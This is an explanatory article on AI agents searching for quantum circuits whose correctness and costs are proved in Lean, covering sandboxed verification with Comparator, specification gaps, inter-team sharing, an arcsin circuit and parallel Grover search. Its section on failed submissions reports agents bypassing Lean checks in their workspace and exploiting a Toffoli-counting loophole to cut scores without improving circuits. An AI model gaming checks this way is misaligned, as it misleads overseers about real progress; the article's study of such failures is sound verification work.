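Google's verifier therefore rebuilds every submission in a clean sandbox, sealed off from the agents' workspace. It uses a tool called Comparator. The Lean FRO, which develops Lean, first built Comparator for a series of AI mathematics competitions. The tool takes a "challenge" file and a "solution" file. Here the challenge is the frozen specification with its gaps, and the solution is the agent's completed version.

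According to Comparator's page on Reservoir, Lean's package index, the tool compiles both files in a sandbox and exports their definitions and proofs. It then compares the two exports and checks the solution with the kernel again. Any program hidden in the agent's file can run only inside the sandbox, so it cannot interfere with the comparison.

A submission has to meet three conditions to pass:

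- **Unchanged statements and definitions.** The target theorems must match the specification, and so must every definition they depend on, including the definitions behind those definitions. This rules out the restricted theorem and the altered AND.
- **Only the three standard axioms.** One of them, propext, makes two statements equal if each implies the other. Quot.sound lets equivalent objects count as equal, and Classical.choice picks an element from any collection that has one. Mathematicians use all three routinely.
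- **A proved cost equal to the claimed one.** The theorem about resources must reduce to the explicit number or formula that the agent claimed.

Lean treats "sorry" as an axiom, so the condition on axioms also catches unfinished proofs. The condition also excludes native evaluation, in which compiled code does a calculation and the kernel accepts the answer without repeating it. Native evaluation would be a convenient way to count the gates in a long circuit, but Ammanamanchi and colleagues point out that bugs in compiled code have already led to proofs of false statements.

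The condition on cost is needed because Comparator alone cannot check whether an agent has filled a gap sensibly. Reservoir warns that a person or another program must always check how a solution fills in a missing definition. In the AND example, an agent could define the claimed cost as "the number of qubits times the number of T gates in my circuit". The proof for the fifth gap would then be trivial, and nobody would learn whether the cost is 40 or 40 million. Google's verifier therefore requires an explicit number, which is 436,509,499,221 for the enzyme circuit.

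The agent also has to supply the definition of the circuit. Only the correctness theorem rules out a useless circuit, so people have to state the theorem strictly enough to do that. In the enzyme problem, for instance, they had to make sure that a circuit with no gates would not satisfy it.

### Submissions that failed

Shirobokov and colleagues sorted the flawed submissions and claims into two groups. The first group contained broken proofs and wrong resource estimates. Some submissions had bypassed the Lean checks in the agents' workspace, and some estimates came from inaccurate scripts. The external verifier and criticism from other teams' agents filtered these out.

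The second group exploited gaps in the specifications. Some submissions, for example, lowered the score without improving the circuit by exploiting how a specification counted Toffoli gates. As a simple illustration, suppose the cost rule in the AND example counted T gates but left out Toffoli gates. The circuit with two Toffoli gates would then count as having no T gates, so its cost would drop from 40 to 0. The submission would still pass, because its statements, definitions and axioms would all be in order and the proved cost would equal the claimed one.

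The verifier cannot catch a case like this, since the proof is valid. Researchers and teams had to fix the gaps in the specification themselves. In the final versions for the three scientific problems, the correctness proof covers a circuit made of Clifford gates, T gates and measurements, with every Toffoli gate broken down into those operations. The resource estimate therefore does not depend on a separate value assigned to Toffoli gates.

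### How the teams shared work

Several teams worked on the same problem, seven of them on the light-sensitive molecule. They shared their results through a wiki and discussed unfinished ideas at conferences.

The wiki had a directory for each problem, with the best verified solution, reusable Lean files, and notes that labelled ideas as verified, promising or dead ends. A new team could start from the best solution. To replace it, a submission had to pass the external check and normally lower the cost by at least 5%, so that teams would not waste effort adapting to small updates. Because the proofs kept growing, a smaller reduction was enough if the new version also shortened the Lean code by at least 20%.

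Every four hours, agents from different teams held a conference on a shared forum. They asked questions, criticised each other's claims and proposed designs for other teams to test. The rules encouraged them to reply to each other directly rather than post status reports. A claim made at a conference did not count until a team had proved it and published it on the wiki.

The verifier had already established what each circuit on the wiki does and what resources it uses, so a team could build on a circuit without reading it or trusting whoever wrote it. In one case, a team imported Lean modules that another team had proved, and a third team used them in its fusion circuit. The notes on ideas were less certain, because they were reviewed summaries without formal proofs, but they also saved work. One note contained a proof that a tempting shortcut fails, and other teams dropped two proposals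 as a result. However, a solution that exploited a gap in the specification would still pass the check, and other teams could then build on it.

For the light-sensitive molecule, the record passed from one team to another eight times after the first team's initial run. The largest single improvement reduced the circuit's resource use by 34%. One team proposed it at a conference, and another refined and proved it.

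Shirobokov and colleagues estimated where the ideas behind the savings came from in the three scientific problems, counting only savings made after both the wiki and the conferences were in use. On average, 61% of the cost reduction came from ideas within a team, 24% from conferences and 15% from other teams' wiki entries or Lean files. They measured the reduction on a logarithmic scale, so two successive halvings of the cost count equally. The shares varied widely between problems, with other teams' ideas accounting for 13% of the reduction in the fusion problem and 63% in the enzyme problem. Credit was hard to assign because a single proof often combined ideas from several places. The shares do not measure how well the teams would have done in isolation.

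### What people still have to trust

Anyone who relies on a verified result has to trust the software that checked it. The Lean Language Reference lists the assumptions that remain even after the strictest check: Lean's logic is sound, Comparator and its sandbox work, and the kernels don't all share a bug. Comparator can run a proof through several kernels from different developers, so a false proof would pass only if every kernel accepted it.

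Comparator is fairly new. In a December 2025 discussion in the Zulip Chat Archive (2025), Jason Rute asked for it to be "battle-tested" before the Lean community came to depend on it. Ammanamanchi and colleagues consider it an important step but say it does not cover every problem. They give the "apply?" bug as an example, although Comparator's extra pass through the kernel should reject a theorem that never had a complete proof.

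People must trust the library's definitions just as much, because the verifier checks only that they have not changed. Suppose the library's T gate rotated the amplitude of 1 by 90 degrees instead of 45. That would be a Clifford gate, so Lean would accept valid proofs about circuits built from it, but the proofs would be useless. Theorems that connect one definition to another give some protection. If the library had a mistake in its weakest-precondition rules but not in its definition of what programs do, nobody could prove the equation that links the two. But the wrong T gate would appear on both sides of that equation, so it would go unnoticed.

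People also decide which energy function the specification uses, which inputs the circuit must handle, how much error to allow and which parts of the calculation to include in the resource count. The specification for the light-sensitive molecule, like the earlier competing design, leaves out the resources needed to prepare the initial state and read out the result.

*Lean-QuantumAlg* describes several ways in which a resource count can go wrong. An agent asked to show that three controlled-NOT gates can swap two qubits might prove that 3 = 1 + 1 + 1, which is true but unconnected to the circuit. Other counts treat a subroutine that needs many gates as a single gate, or leave out repeated runs. Google's specifications avoid the first mistake by applying the counting rule to the same circuit that the correctness theorem covers. Avoiding the others depends on the judgement of the people who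 write the rules.

Lean proved the costs of the new circuits, but the baselines are estimates that Shirobokov and colleagues worked out by hand from published papers on earlier designs. Each saving is therefore a ratio between an estimate and a proved number. For the enzyme, the best published cost was 2.26 trillion. They lowered this baseline to 1.09 trillion, mainly by adding improvements from later research, and reported a saving of 2.49×. Against the published figure, the saving would have been about 5.2×. They chose the stricter comparison in this case, but Lean cannot check whether a baseline is the strongest one available.

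### When a formal statement misses its meaning

Mistakes in specifications are common in other uses of Lean. Ammanamanchi and colleagues examined five collections of mathematical problems that researchers use to test AI provers. Each problem is stated in ordinary language and in Lean, and the AI must prove the Lean statement. Counting copies and revised editions, the collections came in 13 versions with about 10,000 problems in total. Automatic checks produced 4,833 warnings, and for 398 of them Lean confirmed a defect, such as a counterexample to the supposed theorem. These numbers do not give an error rate, because many problems appear in several versions and some warnings are false alarms.

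One mistaken statement in linear algebra dropped the original problem's condition that the space have finitely many dimensions. Another had contradictory assumptions, from which anything follows, so a prover could "solve" the problem without doing the mathematics. Some mistakes came from Lean's conventions. Lean defines division by zero as 0 and, for natural numbers, defines 2 − 3 as 0. A cost rule that subtracted one gate count from another could therefore give 0 where the author expected an error or a negative number.

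Ordinary language can also be ambiguous before anyone translates it. *Lean-QuantumAlg* mentions a problem by the mathematician Paul Erdős that needed a second proof after people clarified what the question meant.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, studied a different gap, between a formal proof and the written argument that accompanies it. OpenAI had published both for its result that a solution of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can become infinite ("blow up") in finite time. Bastounis and colleagues found that the two proofs differ in places. One estimate in the written proof uses four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean theorem needs five. Elsewhere, the Lean proof reaches a different bound by a different argument.

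In a simpler example, they gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a false proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1, and asked for a Lean version. The proof wrongly factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², but the model returned a valid proof based on the correct roots. Anyone who saw only that Lean had accepted the translation might have concluded that the original argument was right.

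Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean proof establishes OpenAI's theorem. They object to the written proof, which Lean did not check. Lean likewise proved that each of Google's circuits works with the stated resources, but it did not check the explanations people wrote of how the circuits work and where the savings come from. Those explanations aren't needed to run a circuit, but anyone who wants to use the same idea in another circuit needs them and has to check them in the usual way.

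Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical writing, and that the task is even harder than the halting problem, the classic example of a problem that no program can always solve. This limits what an automatic translator can guarantee for arbitrary texts, but it does not prevent experts from getting five particular specifications right.

### Is it enough to review the specification?

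Shirobokov and colleagues say that researchers need to review only the specification before a run and can then trust any solution that passes. This would save a lot of work, because nobody would have to read the circuits or the proofs.

*Lean-QuantumAlg* gives an idea of how much people would still have to read. Its library includes a proof about a quantum attack on RSA-2048, a widely used encryption standard, and the proof draws on about 193,000 lines of code. A reviewer who already trusts the shared framework has to read 0.43% of them, or about 830 lines. A reviewer who doesn't has to read 2.29%, or about 4,400 lines, because the meaning of a theorem depends on all the definitions behind it. Google's library is different, but its specifications also rest on shared definitions, which a proper review would have to include. The number of lines is also a poor guide to difficulty, because judging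 a single line that sets the range of allowed inputs may take an expert in plasma physics.

The Toffoli loophole is evidence against relying on a single review. People had written the specification with care, and agents still found a way to lower the score without improving the circuit. Google's specifications probably got closer attention than most of the problems that Ammanamanchi and colleagues examined, but they were also tested harder, because the agents searched for lower scores over many rounds and exploiting a gap in the scoring rule is an easy way to get a lower score.

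Reading the specification is enough to know what a verified solution proves, but examining the solutions also helps reveal gaps in the specification. When researchers can trace a reduction in resources to a real change in the circuit, such as dropping a 247-qubit register in the enzyme simulation, a loophole is a less likely explanation. If they cannot explain a reduction, they have reason to reread the specification.

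## Computing arcsin: where testing stops and proof takes over

The smallest of the five problems is to design a circuit that, given a number y between −1 and 1, computes arcsin(y), the angle whose sine is y. This is the only one for which an ordinary computer can quickly test good designs, so it gives an idea of how much the agents could achieve with tests and how much they needed proofs for.

Quantum algorithms use arcsin to turn numbers into amplitudes. Rotating a qubit from |0⟩ by an angle θ gives cos θ|0⟩ + sin θ|1⟩, so an algorithm that needs |1⟩ to have the amplitude y must rotate the qubit by arcsin(y). For y = 0.6, the angle is about 36.9 degrees and the amplitudes are 0.8 and 0.6. If y differs between the branches of a superposition, the circuit must compute the angle in every branch. Shirobokov and colleagues list several uses, including loading probability distributions and solving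 systems of linear equations, and say that arcsin often accounts for most of the T gates used to turn numbers into amplitudes. *Quantum algorithm for the collision-coalescence of cloud droplets* (2026) also uses arcsin, approximating it with a separate polynomial on each of several intervals.

### What the circuit has to do

The input register holds y in 25 bits: one for the sign, one for the whole part and 23 after the binary point. Neighbouring inputs are therefore 2⁻²³ (about 1.19 × 10⁻⁷) apart, and there are 16,777,217 inputs from −1 to 1. A second 25-bit register holds a number b. The circuit must add z(y), its approximation of arcsin(y), to b, wrapping around if the sum is too large for the register, and return its ancillas to 0. For every input from −1 to 1, z(y) must be within 1.25 × 10⁻⁷ of arcsin(y). This tolerance is slightly larger than the gap between neighbouring numbers.

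The specification allows only the value of z(y) to be approximate. The circuit must add exactly the same z(y) whatever b is, for all 2⁵⁰ combinations of y and b. This includes values of y outside the range −1 to 1, where the error limit does not apply.

The rule is strict because an algorithm usually computes the angle, uses it for a rotation and then removes it by running the arcsin circuit backwards. If z(y) depended on b or on a random measurement result, the backward run might not subtract what the forward run had added, and the register would not return to its original state.

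### Why arcsin is expensive

The graph of arcsin becomes vertical at −1 and 1. Between the last input below 1 and 1, arcsin rises by about 0.0005, which is 3,900 times the permitted error. A single polynomial for the whole range would need a very high degree to match this steep rise. Another method, CORDIC, approximates arcsin with a series of shifts and additions, but a reversible version builds up long chains of multiplications. Shirobokov and colleagues ran the published code of a quantum CORDIC circuit on their input format and found errors of up to 0.009.

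Their baseline is a circuit by Häner, Roetteler and Svore (2018), in *Optimizing Quantum Circuits for Arithmetic*. It uses a polynomial for inputs up to 0.5 and avoids the steep part with the identity

arcsin(x) = π/2 − 2 arcsin(√((1 − x)/2)).

For x between 0.5 and 1, the square root lies between 0 and 0.5, where the polynomial works well. *Optimised T counts and active volume estimates* (2025) traces this method to Cephes, a mathematics library for ordinary computers, and gives a simpler quantum version.

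An ordinary program calculates the square root only for large inputs, but a quantum circuit has to include it for every input. The square root accounts for more than two thirds of the baseline's T gates.

### Circuits that an ordinary computer can test

The agents began with a restricted kind of circuit called kickmix, which comes from *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026). The paper estimates what a quantum computer would need to break the cryptography that protects Bitcoin. Babbush and colleagues withheld their circuits to prevent misuse and instead published cryptographic evidence that the circuits had passed a large number of tests. To run those tests, they needed circuits that an ordinary computer could simulate.

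A kickmix circuit can use NOT, controlled-NOT, Toffoli and controlled-swap gates, which turn one string of 0s and 1s into another. It can also reverse the sign of an amplitude when one, two or three chosen qubits are all 1, and it can erase qubits by measuring them. If the input is a single string, the state after each of these operations is still a single string with a sign. A simulator therefore needs to store only one bit per qubit and one more for the sign, instead of every amplitude.

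Erasing a qubit is the least obvious of these operations. Suppose an ancilla holds the AND of two qubits a and b. The circuit applies a Hadamard gate to the ancilla and measures it. If the outcome is 0, the ancilla is erased and nothing else changes. If the outcome is 1, every branch in which a and b are both 1 has the wrong sign. This side effect, called phase kickback, gave kickmix the first half of its name. The circuit corrects the sign with a controlled-Z gate, a Clifford gate that reverses the sign when both of its qubits are 1.

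The simulator replaces the measurement with a coin toss. If the toss gives 1 and the ancilla held 1, the simulator flips the stored sign. A circuit without the repair ends with the wrong sign in half of the runs where a and b are both 1, so a few tests are enough to expose the mistake.

Simulating a kickmix circuit takes time proportional to its number of operations. *Leveraging verifiable structure in quantum circuits to find more efficient compilations* (Khattar, Rubin and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator that runs 60 billion operations per second on one processor core. At that speed, it could run a 10,000-operation circuit on all 16,777,217 values of y, for one value of b, in about three seconds. An agent can therefore change a circuit, find out almost immediately whether it still works, and try something else.

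Running the same circuit on all 2⁵⁰ combinations of y and b would take about six years on one core. Even that would not be a complete test, because the random measurement outcomes differ from run to run. For a related problem with 3.1 million inputs, Khattar and colleagues simulate the circuit 64 times on each input to cover different outcomes.

When there are too many inputs to test them all, testers usually test a random sample. Babbush and colleagues used 9,024 random inputs. A circuit that fails on more than 1% of inputs would pass that many tests with a probability of at most 0.99⁹⁰²⁴, or about 2⁻¹³⁰. That was enough for their purpose, because Shor's algorithm still works if a small share of the values in the superposition are wrong.

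The arcsin specification allows no exceptions. Suppose a circuit is wrong only at y = 1 and y = −1. A random sample of 10,000 inputs between −1 and 1 would have about a 0.1% chance of including either one. A careful tester would check the endpoints, but an error in an unexpected place could easily go unnoticed.

### From tested circuits to proved ones

The search for an arcsin circuit produced three main results:

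| How the agents found the circuit | Logical qubits | T gates | Spacetime cost | Saving over the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kickmix tests | 102 | 4,884 | 498,168 | 217× |
| Lean, with gates that kickmix also allows | 100 | 4,152 | 415,200 | 260× |
| Lean, with gates that kickmix does not allow | 100 | 3,698 | 369,800 | 292× |

Using only tests, the agents reduced the cost by a factor of 217. After switching to Lean, they lowered it by 17% while still using only kickmix gates, and then by another 11% with a design that kickmix cannot express. On a logarithmic scale, the search that relied on tests accounts for about 95% of the total reduction, and the non-kickmix design for about 2%.

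In the paper's main text, Shirobokov and colleagues attribute the whole reduction to 415,200 to the kickmix search. But according to their appendix, that search ended at 498,168, and the agents were already using the Lean library when they reached 415,200. Kickmix tests could also have checked the circuit with 4,152 T gates, so this last 17% reduction may have come from searching longer rather than from having proofs.

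### How the new circuit works

The new circuit has no square root. It covers the steep part of the curve with many narrow intervals and uses a different quadratic formula on each:

1. Since arcsin(−y) = −arcsin(y), the circuit works with |y| and uses the sign of y to correct the result.
2. It finds out which of 440 intervals between 0 and 1 contains |y|. It stores the interval's number, s, and the position of |y| within the interval, t.
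3. It looks up three coefficients for that interval, A, B and C.
4. It adds |y| + A + Bt + Ct² to b, or subtracts it if y is negative.
5. It erases the coefficients by measurement and reverses the remaining steps, which restores y and returns the ancillas to 0.

The width of each interval is roughly proportional to its distance from 1. Close to 1, arcsin(|y|) is approximately π/2 − √(2d), where d = 1 − |y|. On an interval from d to 1.1d, for example, the square root always has the same shape, only scaled by √d. A quadratic therefore fits it with the same relative error at every distance, and the absolute error shrinks as |y| approaches 1. The intervals don't have to keep narrowing forever, because every input is at least 2⁻²³ away from 1, except 1 itself, which the circuit handles separately.

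This choice of widths also makes the right interval easy to find. The number of leading zeros in the binary form of 1 − |y| shows roughly how far |y| is from 1. The circuit counts these zeros and shifts the remaining digits left by that many places to get t.

The circuit saves qubits by reusing them. The two registers use 50 of its 100 qubits, which leaves 50 ancillas. As soon as the circuit has added the leading 19 bits of A to b, it erases those 19 bits and uses their qubits for other values, including t² and coefficient bits it had not yet looked up. The interval number has nine bits but needs only two extra ancillas, because the other seven bits are already in t or can replace a bit that the circuit can recompute later.

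Looking up the coefficients takes many T gates. An ordinary program would read one row of a table from memory. A quantum circuit may have to handle all 440 intervals at once, so it computes each bit of a coefficient as a logical formula in the nine bits of s. Shirobokov and colleagues give the example

s₁s₄ ⊕ s₂s₃s₇ ⊕ s₅.

The additions are controlled-NOT gates and the products are ANDs, so only the products use T gates. In the best kickmix version, looking up the coefficients and adding them to b took 1,348 of the 4,152 T gates.

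### The block that kickmix could not express

The last improvement replaced most of these ANDs with what Shirobokov and colleagues call inner-product blocks. A block computes a sum of products, such as ab ⊕ cd, and writes it directly into a coefficient qubit.

The principle is easiest to see with a single product, ab. A Hadamard gate first puts the target qubit q into an equal superposition of 0 and 1. Four T gates or inverse T gates then rotate the amplitudes:

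- by +45 degrees where q is 1
- by −45 degrees where a ⊕ q is 1
- by −45 degrees where b ⊕ q is 1
- by +45 degrees where a ⊕ b ⊕ q is 1

If a and b are both 1, the rotations add up to −90 degrees in the branch with q = 0 and +90 degrees in the branch with q = 1. This 180-degree difference changes the relative sign of the branches. For all other values of a and b, the rotations cancel in both branches. The target is therefore in |−⟩ if ab = 1 and in |+⟩ otherwise. Another Hadamard gate turns these states into |1⟩ and |0⟩, so the target holds ab. A Clifford gate removes the remaining 90-degree phase.

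For one product, this takes four T gates, the same as an ordinary AND. A block for several products can share rotations between them, so r products take 2r + 2 T gates instead of the 4r that separate ANDs would use. Two products take 6 T gates instead of 8, and seven products, the most in any block of the circuit, take 16 instead of 28.

Kickmix treats a Toffoli gate as a single instruction, so an agent restricted to kickmix cannot take several Toffoli gates apart and merge their rotations. A kickmix simulator also could not simulate the merged version, because the target qubit is in a superposition until the merged block ends.

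Each block also leaves a sign that depends on s. The circuit cancels these signs with Clifford gates before returning the result, as the library's definition of a clean subroutine requires.

The final circuit has 776 ordinary ANDs and 41 inner-product blocks. The ANDs use 4 T gates each, or 3,104 in total. The 26 blocks that run before the circuit adds A to b use 364 T gates, and the 15 that run afterwards use 230. The total is 3,104 + 364 + 230 = 3,698, as claimed. The best kickmix version had 1,038 ANDs, so the blocks replaced 262 of them and used 594 T gates instead of 1,048, which saved 454.

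### Did this step need a proof?

Shirobokov and colleagues describe the final circuit as hard to verify outside Lean. This is true if the circuit is given as an unexplained list of gates. Once people have recognised the blocks, they could go back to testing it. A block has one target qubit and at most seven products of two factors, so an ordinary computer could try every combination of the factors, of which there are at most 16,384. The simulator could then treat the block as one new instruction and track the sign it leaves behind.

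But someone would have had to think of the block before adding it to the simulator. Lean can check a proof about any gates the specification allows, so the agents could use a construction nobody had anticipated. The three scientific simulations have no kickmix version of the whole circuit, so proofs were the only way to check a complete design.

During the early search for an arcsin circuit, the agents changed the design constantly and most changes failed, so they relied on tests, which gave an answer in seconds without a proof. The best tested circuit then became the starting point for the work in Lean. Any circuit that a kickmix simulator can run can also have a Lean proof, so the agents did not have to give up anything they had found. The proof covers all 2⁵⁰ combinations of y and b and every measurement outcome, which the tests could only sample.

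### What the 290× compares

DeepMind described the result as a "290x speedup" in its announcement, quoted in らぼまる's *Google DeepMind、Gemini 4で量子アルゴリズム改善論文を発表* (2026), a Japanese news item. The 290x figure is the reduction in spacetime cost. On the kind of machine the paper assumes, the running time follows the number of T gates, which fell by a factor of 119.

The comparison favors the baseline in some ways. The 2018 circuit's errors reach about 10⁻⁶, eight times the limit that the new circuit had to meet, and a more accurate version would need more resources. Shirobokov and colleagues also counted only the 2018 circuit's two largest parts, the polynomial and the square root, leaving out the qubits that hold values between the two parts and the gates that select between the results.

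In other ways the baseline is weak. Its count includes 17,304 Toffoli gates for undoing the polynomial calculation, although erasing by measurement usually takes fewer, and the new circuit erases its own coefficients that way without any T gates. Its square-root circuit is also out of date. In a footnote, Shirobokov and colleagues mention a newer circuit for 1/√x that uses 7,735 Toffoli gates and 260 qubits. They estimate that it could improve the baseline by a factor of up to three, which would bring the saving down to about 97×.

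Adding up the published gate counts gives a somewhat smaller correction. The polynomial takes 34,608 Toffoli gates and the newer circuit takes 7,735. Multiplying by x to get √x and then undoing the multiplication takes about 4,200 more. With 260 qubits, the spacetime cost is about 48 million, or 131 times that of the new arcsin circuit. The newer circuit is also accurate to 24 bits, and the old square root was the main source of the baseline's error.

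A saving of roughly 100× is therefore a fairer estimate of the progress over what experts could have built from published parts in late 2026. Even this estimate may not hold, because Khattar and colleagues published the newer square-root circuit as a starting point for a programming competition and had already found much better circuits with their own AI agents.

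## Parallel search: a proof for lists of any large size

The arcsin specification covers a finite number of input combinations, 2⁵⁰. The second problem, searching an unsorted list, has no fixed size, so the agents had to prove how many steps a search takes on every list above some length. No amount of testing could replace that proof, even on a perfect quantum computer.

### Grover's algorithm

Suppose one item in a list of N is marked, and the only way to check an item is to query a subroutine called the oracle. An ordinary computer needs about N/2 queries on average. In 1996 Lov Grover published a quantum algorithm that needs about (π/4)√N. For a million items, that is about 785 queries instead of 500,000.

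The oracle takes an item's number and an answer qubit, and flips the answer qubit if the item is marked. Flipping a qubit in |−⟩ only reverses its sign, so if the answer qubit starts in |−⟩, a query reverses the sign of the marked item's amplitude and leaves the others unchanged. A measurement cannot detect this yet, so the algorithm follows each query with an "inversion about the average", which replaces each amplitude a with 2A − a, where A is the average of all the amplitudes.

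In a list of four items, each amplitude starts at ½. The query changes the marked item's amplitude to −½, which lowers the average to ¼. Inversion about the average then turns ½ into 0 and −½ into 1, so a measurement after one query is certain to return the marked item.

Longer lists take more queries. *Grover's quantum searching algorithm is optimal* (Zalka, 1999) describes the search as a rotation, in which a measurement at angle α finds a marked item with probability sin²α. If k of the N items are marked, α starts at θ, where sin θ = √(k/N), and each query with its inversion adds 2θ. The angle reaches about 90 degrees after (π/4)√(N/k) queries. Further queries take it past 90 degrees and lower the probability of success.

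### The two tasks

In Google's version of the problem, a program makes queries in rounds. Each round can include up to m simultaneous queries, on separate registers that may be entangled with each other. The number of marked items, k, is known in advance. The program has to return one marked item in the find-any task and all k in the find-all task. Shirobokov and colleagues let m and k each take the eleven powers of two from 1 to 1,024, which gives 121 settings for each task.

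A program's score is the expected number of rounds it uses. The score does not count ancillas, measurements, ordinary computation or any other step that does not depend on which items are marked. The program must finish with probability 1 and always give the right answer. Otherwise, an agent could lower its score by stopping early and accepting a few wrong answers.

The condition on gates is essential because, if the free gates could depend on the marked items, a program could output the answer without making any queries. The specification therefore requires one program that works for every possible set of k marked items and gets information about them only through the oracle. The score is an average over all these sets. This average equals the worst case, because a program can shuffle the list at random before it starts without using any queries.

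### What Lean proved

For each setting, the agents proved a bound of the form

expected rounds ≤ R × D

for every sufficiently long list whose length is a power of two. R is an explicit fraction, and D is a fixed reference scale. For find-any, D is (π/4)√(N/(mk)), which for m = 1 is the cost of standard Grover search. For find-all, D is the sum of (π/4)√(N/(mr)) for r from 1 to k, which for m = 1 is the cost of finding the items one after another. Shirobokov and colleagues measured earlier designs on the same scale, so D cancels out of every comparison.

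The bound covers only sufficiently long lists. For example, suppose a program for m = k = 1 takes (½ + 1/π) × (π/4)√N + 1 rounds on average. The number ½ + 1/π is irrational, about 0.81831, so R has to be a slightly larger fraction, such as 0.8184. With that R, the one extra round puts the average above the bound for lists shorter than about 200 million items.

A single angle describes the state of a Grover search, so an ordinary computer can calculate the expected number of rounds for a list of any given length. But doing this for a thousand lengths would prove nothing about longer lists. Suppose a flawed program takes N^0.6/1000 rounds more than it should. On a million items, that adds 4 rounds to about 643, which is easy to overlook. But N^0.6 grows faster than √N, so the extra term reaches √N at 10³⁰ items and eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of it.

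A proof avoids the problem by keeping N as a symbol. Because the programs measure and repeat until they succeed, the proof relies on the library's rules for loops and expected cost. When each round of queries has a cost of 1, these rules give a formula for the score. Finally, the proof uses ordinary mathematical analysis to show that the formula stays below R × D as N grows.

### One query at a time

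Standard Grover search has R = 1, but its last queries add little because the probability of success barely rises as the angle approaches 90 degrees. In 1998 Boyer, Brassard, Høyer and Tapp worked out when to stop early. At 66.8 degrees, a measurement succeeds with probability 0.8446, and a failed search can start again. Each attempt takes 0.742 times as many queries as a full search, so the average total is 0.742/0.8446, or about 0.879 of a full search.

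This is consistent with Zalka's proof that Grover's algorithm is optimal. Zalka showed that no algorithm is more likely than Grover's to succeed after any given number of queries, up to about (π/4)√N. *Generalized Quantum Search with Parallelism* (Gingrich, Williams and Cerf, 2000) explained that stopping early lowers a different quantity, the average number of queries until the first success.

A failed attempt still discards all the rotation built up so far. *Weakly Measured Loops for Quantum Amplitude Amplification* (Fang and Heunen, 2026) avoids this with weak measurements. A weak measurement of strength κ reports success with probability κ sin²α, and a reported success is always correct. If it fails, it multiplies the amplitude of the marked items by √(1 − κ), so the angle decreases slightly and the search can continue from there.

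In the simplest example, the program rotates to 60 degrees and measures with strength ⅔. It succeeds half the time. A failure leaves the angle at 45 degrees, so the program rotates only 15 degrees before measuring again. The expected rotation is 60 + 15 × (½ + ¼ + …) = 75 degrees, compared with 90 for standard Grover search.

The best version of this method keeps the angle close to 45 degrees, where each query raises the probability of success the most. Its cost has two parts:

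- Reaching 45 degrees takes half as many queries as a standard search.
- From then on, each failed check should lower the angle by exactly the 2θ that the next rotation adds. This requires a strength of about 8θ. At 45 degrees, such a check succeeds with probability 4θ, so the program needs 1/(4θ) checks on average. For one marked item, that is about √N/4, or 1/π times the (π/4)√N queries of a standard search.

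The total is ½ + 1/π ≈ 0.818. For a million items, the program makes about 393 queries to reach 45 degrees and another 250 on average before a check succeeds, or 643 in all instead of 785. The checks need no extra queries because, if the answer qubit starts in a state between |−⟩ and |0⟩, one query both reverses the sign of the marked items and provides the weak measurement.

Fang and Heunen proved that no search that keeps returning to one fixed angle in this way can have a limit below 0.818. They published their loop in September 2026, and the agents' circuits for find-any with one query at a time only match it.

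### Finding any marked item in parallel

If a list has one marked item, a program that makes m queries in parallel can split the list into m blocks and search them all at once. Each block has N/m items, so the number of rounds falls by a factor of √m. A hundred parallel queries make the search ten times faster, but the total number of queries rises tenfold. Zalka proved that entangling the registers cannot improve on this factor.

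Running Fang and Heunen's loop in every block gives R ≈ 0.818 for any m. Shirobokov and colleagues put this combination together themselves as the baseline, and the agents' circuits again only match it. Earlier in 2026, *Asymptotic bounds on quantum partial search algorithm* described another improvement to parallel search, but its saving becomes a negligible share of the total as the list grows, so it would not lower the limit that R measures.

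Splitting the list works badly when several items are marked, because nobody knows how many marked items each block contains. The angle grows twice as fast in a block with four marked items as in a block with one, so a schedule that suits one block overshoots in another. Gingrich and colleagues instead had each of the m registers search the whole list independently and measured them all at the same time. This gives R = 0.942 for two registers and 0.997 for 1,024, regardless of k.

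The agents linked the m registers so that the circuit treats the group of m candidates they hold as a single item in a much longer list. A group counts as marked if it contains an odd number of marked items. One round of queries can reverse the sign of exactly these groups, because each marked candidate contributes a factor of −1. In a long list, almost every marked group contains one marked item, and the share of marked groups is about mk/N. The problem is then an ordinary search with a starting angle of √(mk/N), and the weakly measured loop solves it in 0.818 × D rounds.

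This method works for every m and k. It ties in the 21 settings where m or k is 1 and improves the result in the other 100, by a factor ranging from 1.15 (0.942/0.818) for two registers to 1.22 (0.997/0.818) for 1,024. Most of the improvement comes from the linked registers. With early stopping instead of weak measurements, they would reach 0.879, 1.13 times better than 0.997. Fang and Heunen's loop provides the remaining factor of 1.07.

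### Finding all the marked items

A program can unmark each marked item it finds, without extra queries, by flipping the answer qubit back whenever that item comes up. With one register, it can therefore repeat a search k times and find a new item each time.

Grover and Radhakrishnan (2004), in *Quantum search for multiple items using parallel queries*, extended this to m registers. They divided the list at random into m blocks and searched each block as if it contained t marked items, then t − 1, and so on down to 1. This finds every marked item in any block that has at most t of them. Suppose a block contains two marked items and t is 4. The first two searches assume the wrong number and may miss. If both miss, the third assumes the right number, so an exact version of Grover search is certain to find one of the items. The fourth search correctly assumes that one item is left and finds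 it.

The weakness of this method is that random blocks contain uneven numbers of marked items. If 1,024 marked items fall into 1,024 blocks, about 377 blocks get none, while the fullest usually gets five or six. The registers assigned to those empty blocks contribute nothing while the program finds the items in the fuller ones.

The agents' best circuits for k ≤ m don't divide the list at all:

1. The registers hold an equal superposition of all sets of m items.
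2. A round of queries reverses the sign of every set that contains an odd number of the marked items still to be found.
3. A fixed operation moves amplitude between sets. It acts on the Johnson graph, a network in which each point is a set of m items and two points are neighbours if their sets differ in one item. The operation does not depend on which items are marked, so it is free.
4. The program repeats steps 2 and 3 fewer than √(N/m) times, and the amplitude shifts towards sets that contain all the remaining marked items.
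5. A final round of queries identifies the marked items in the set. The program stores them and measures how many there are. If any are missing, it tries again or uses exact searches to find the rest, so the final answer is always complete.

A set with two marked items has the same sign as a set with none. Step 3 turns the pattern of signs into differences in amplitude, as the inversion about the average does in Grover's algorithm. When m = 1, each set contains a single item, all sets are neighbours, and the walk reduces to Grover search.

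The walk also has a simple description that works for every N. Sets with the same number of marked items have the same amplitude, so k + 1 amplitudes are enough to describe the state, even though the number of sets is very large.

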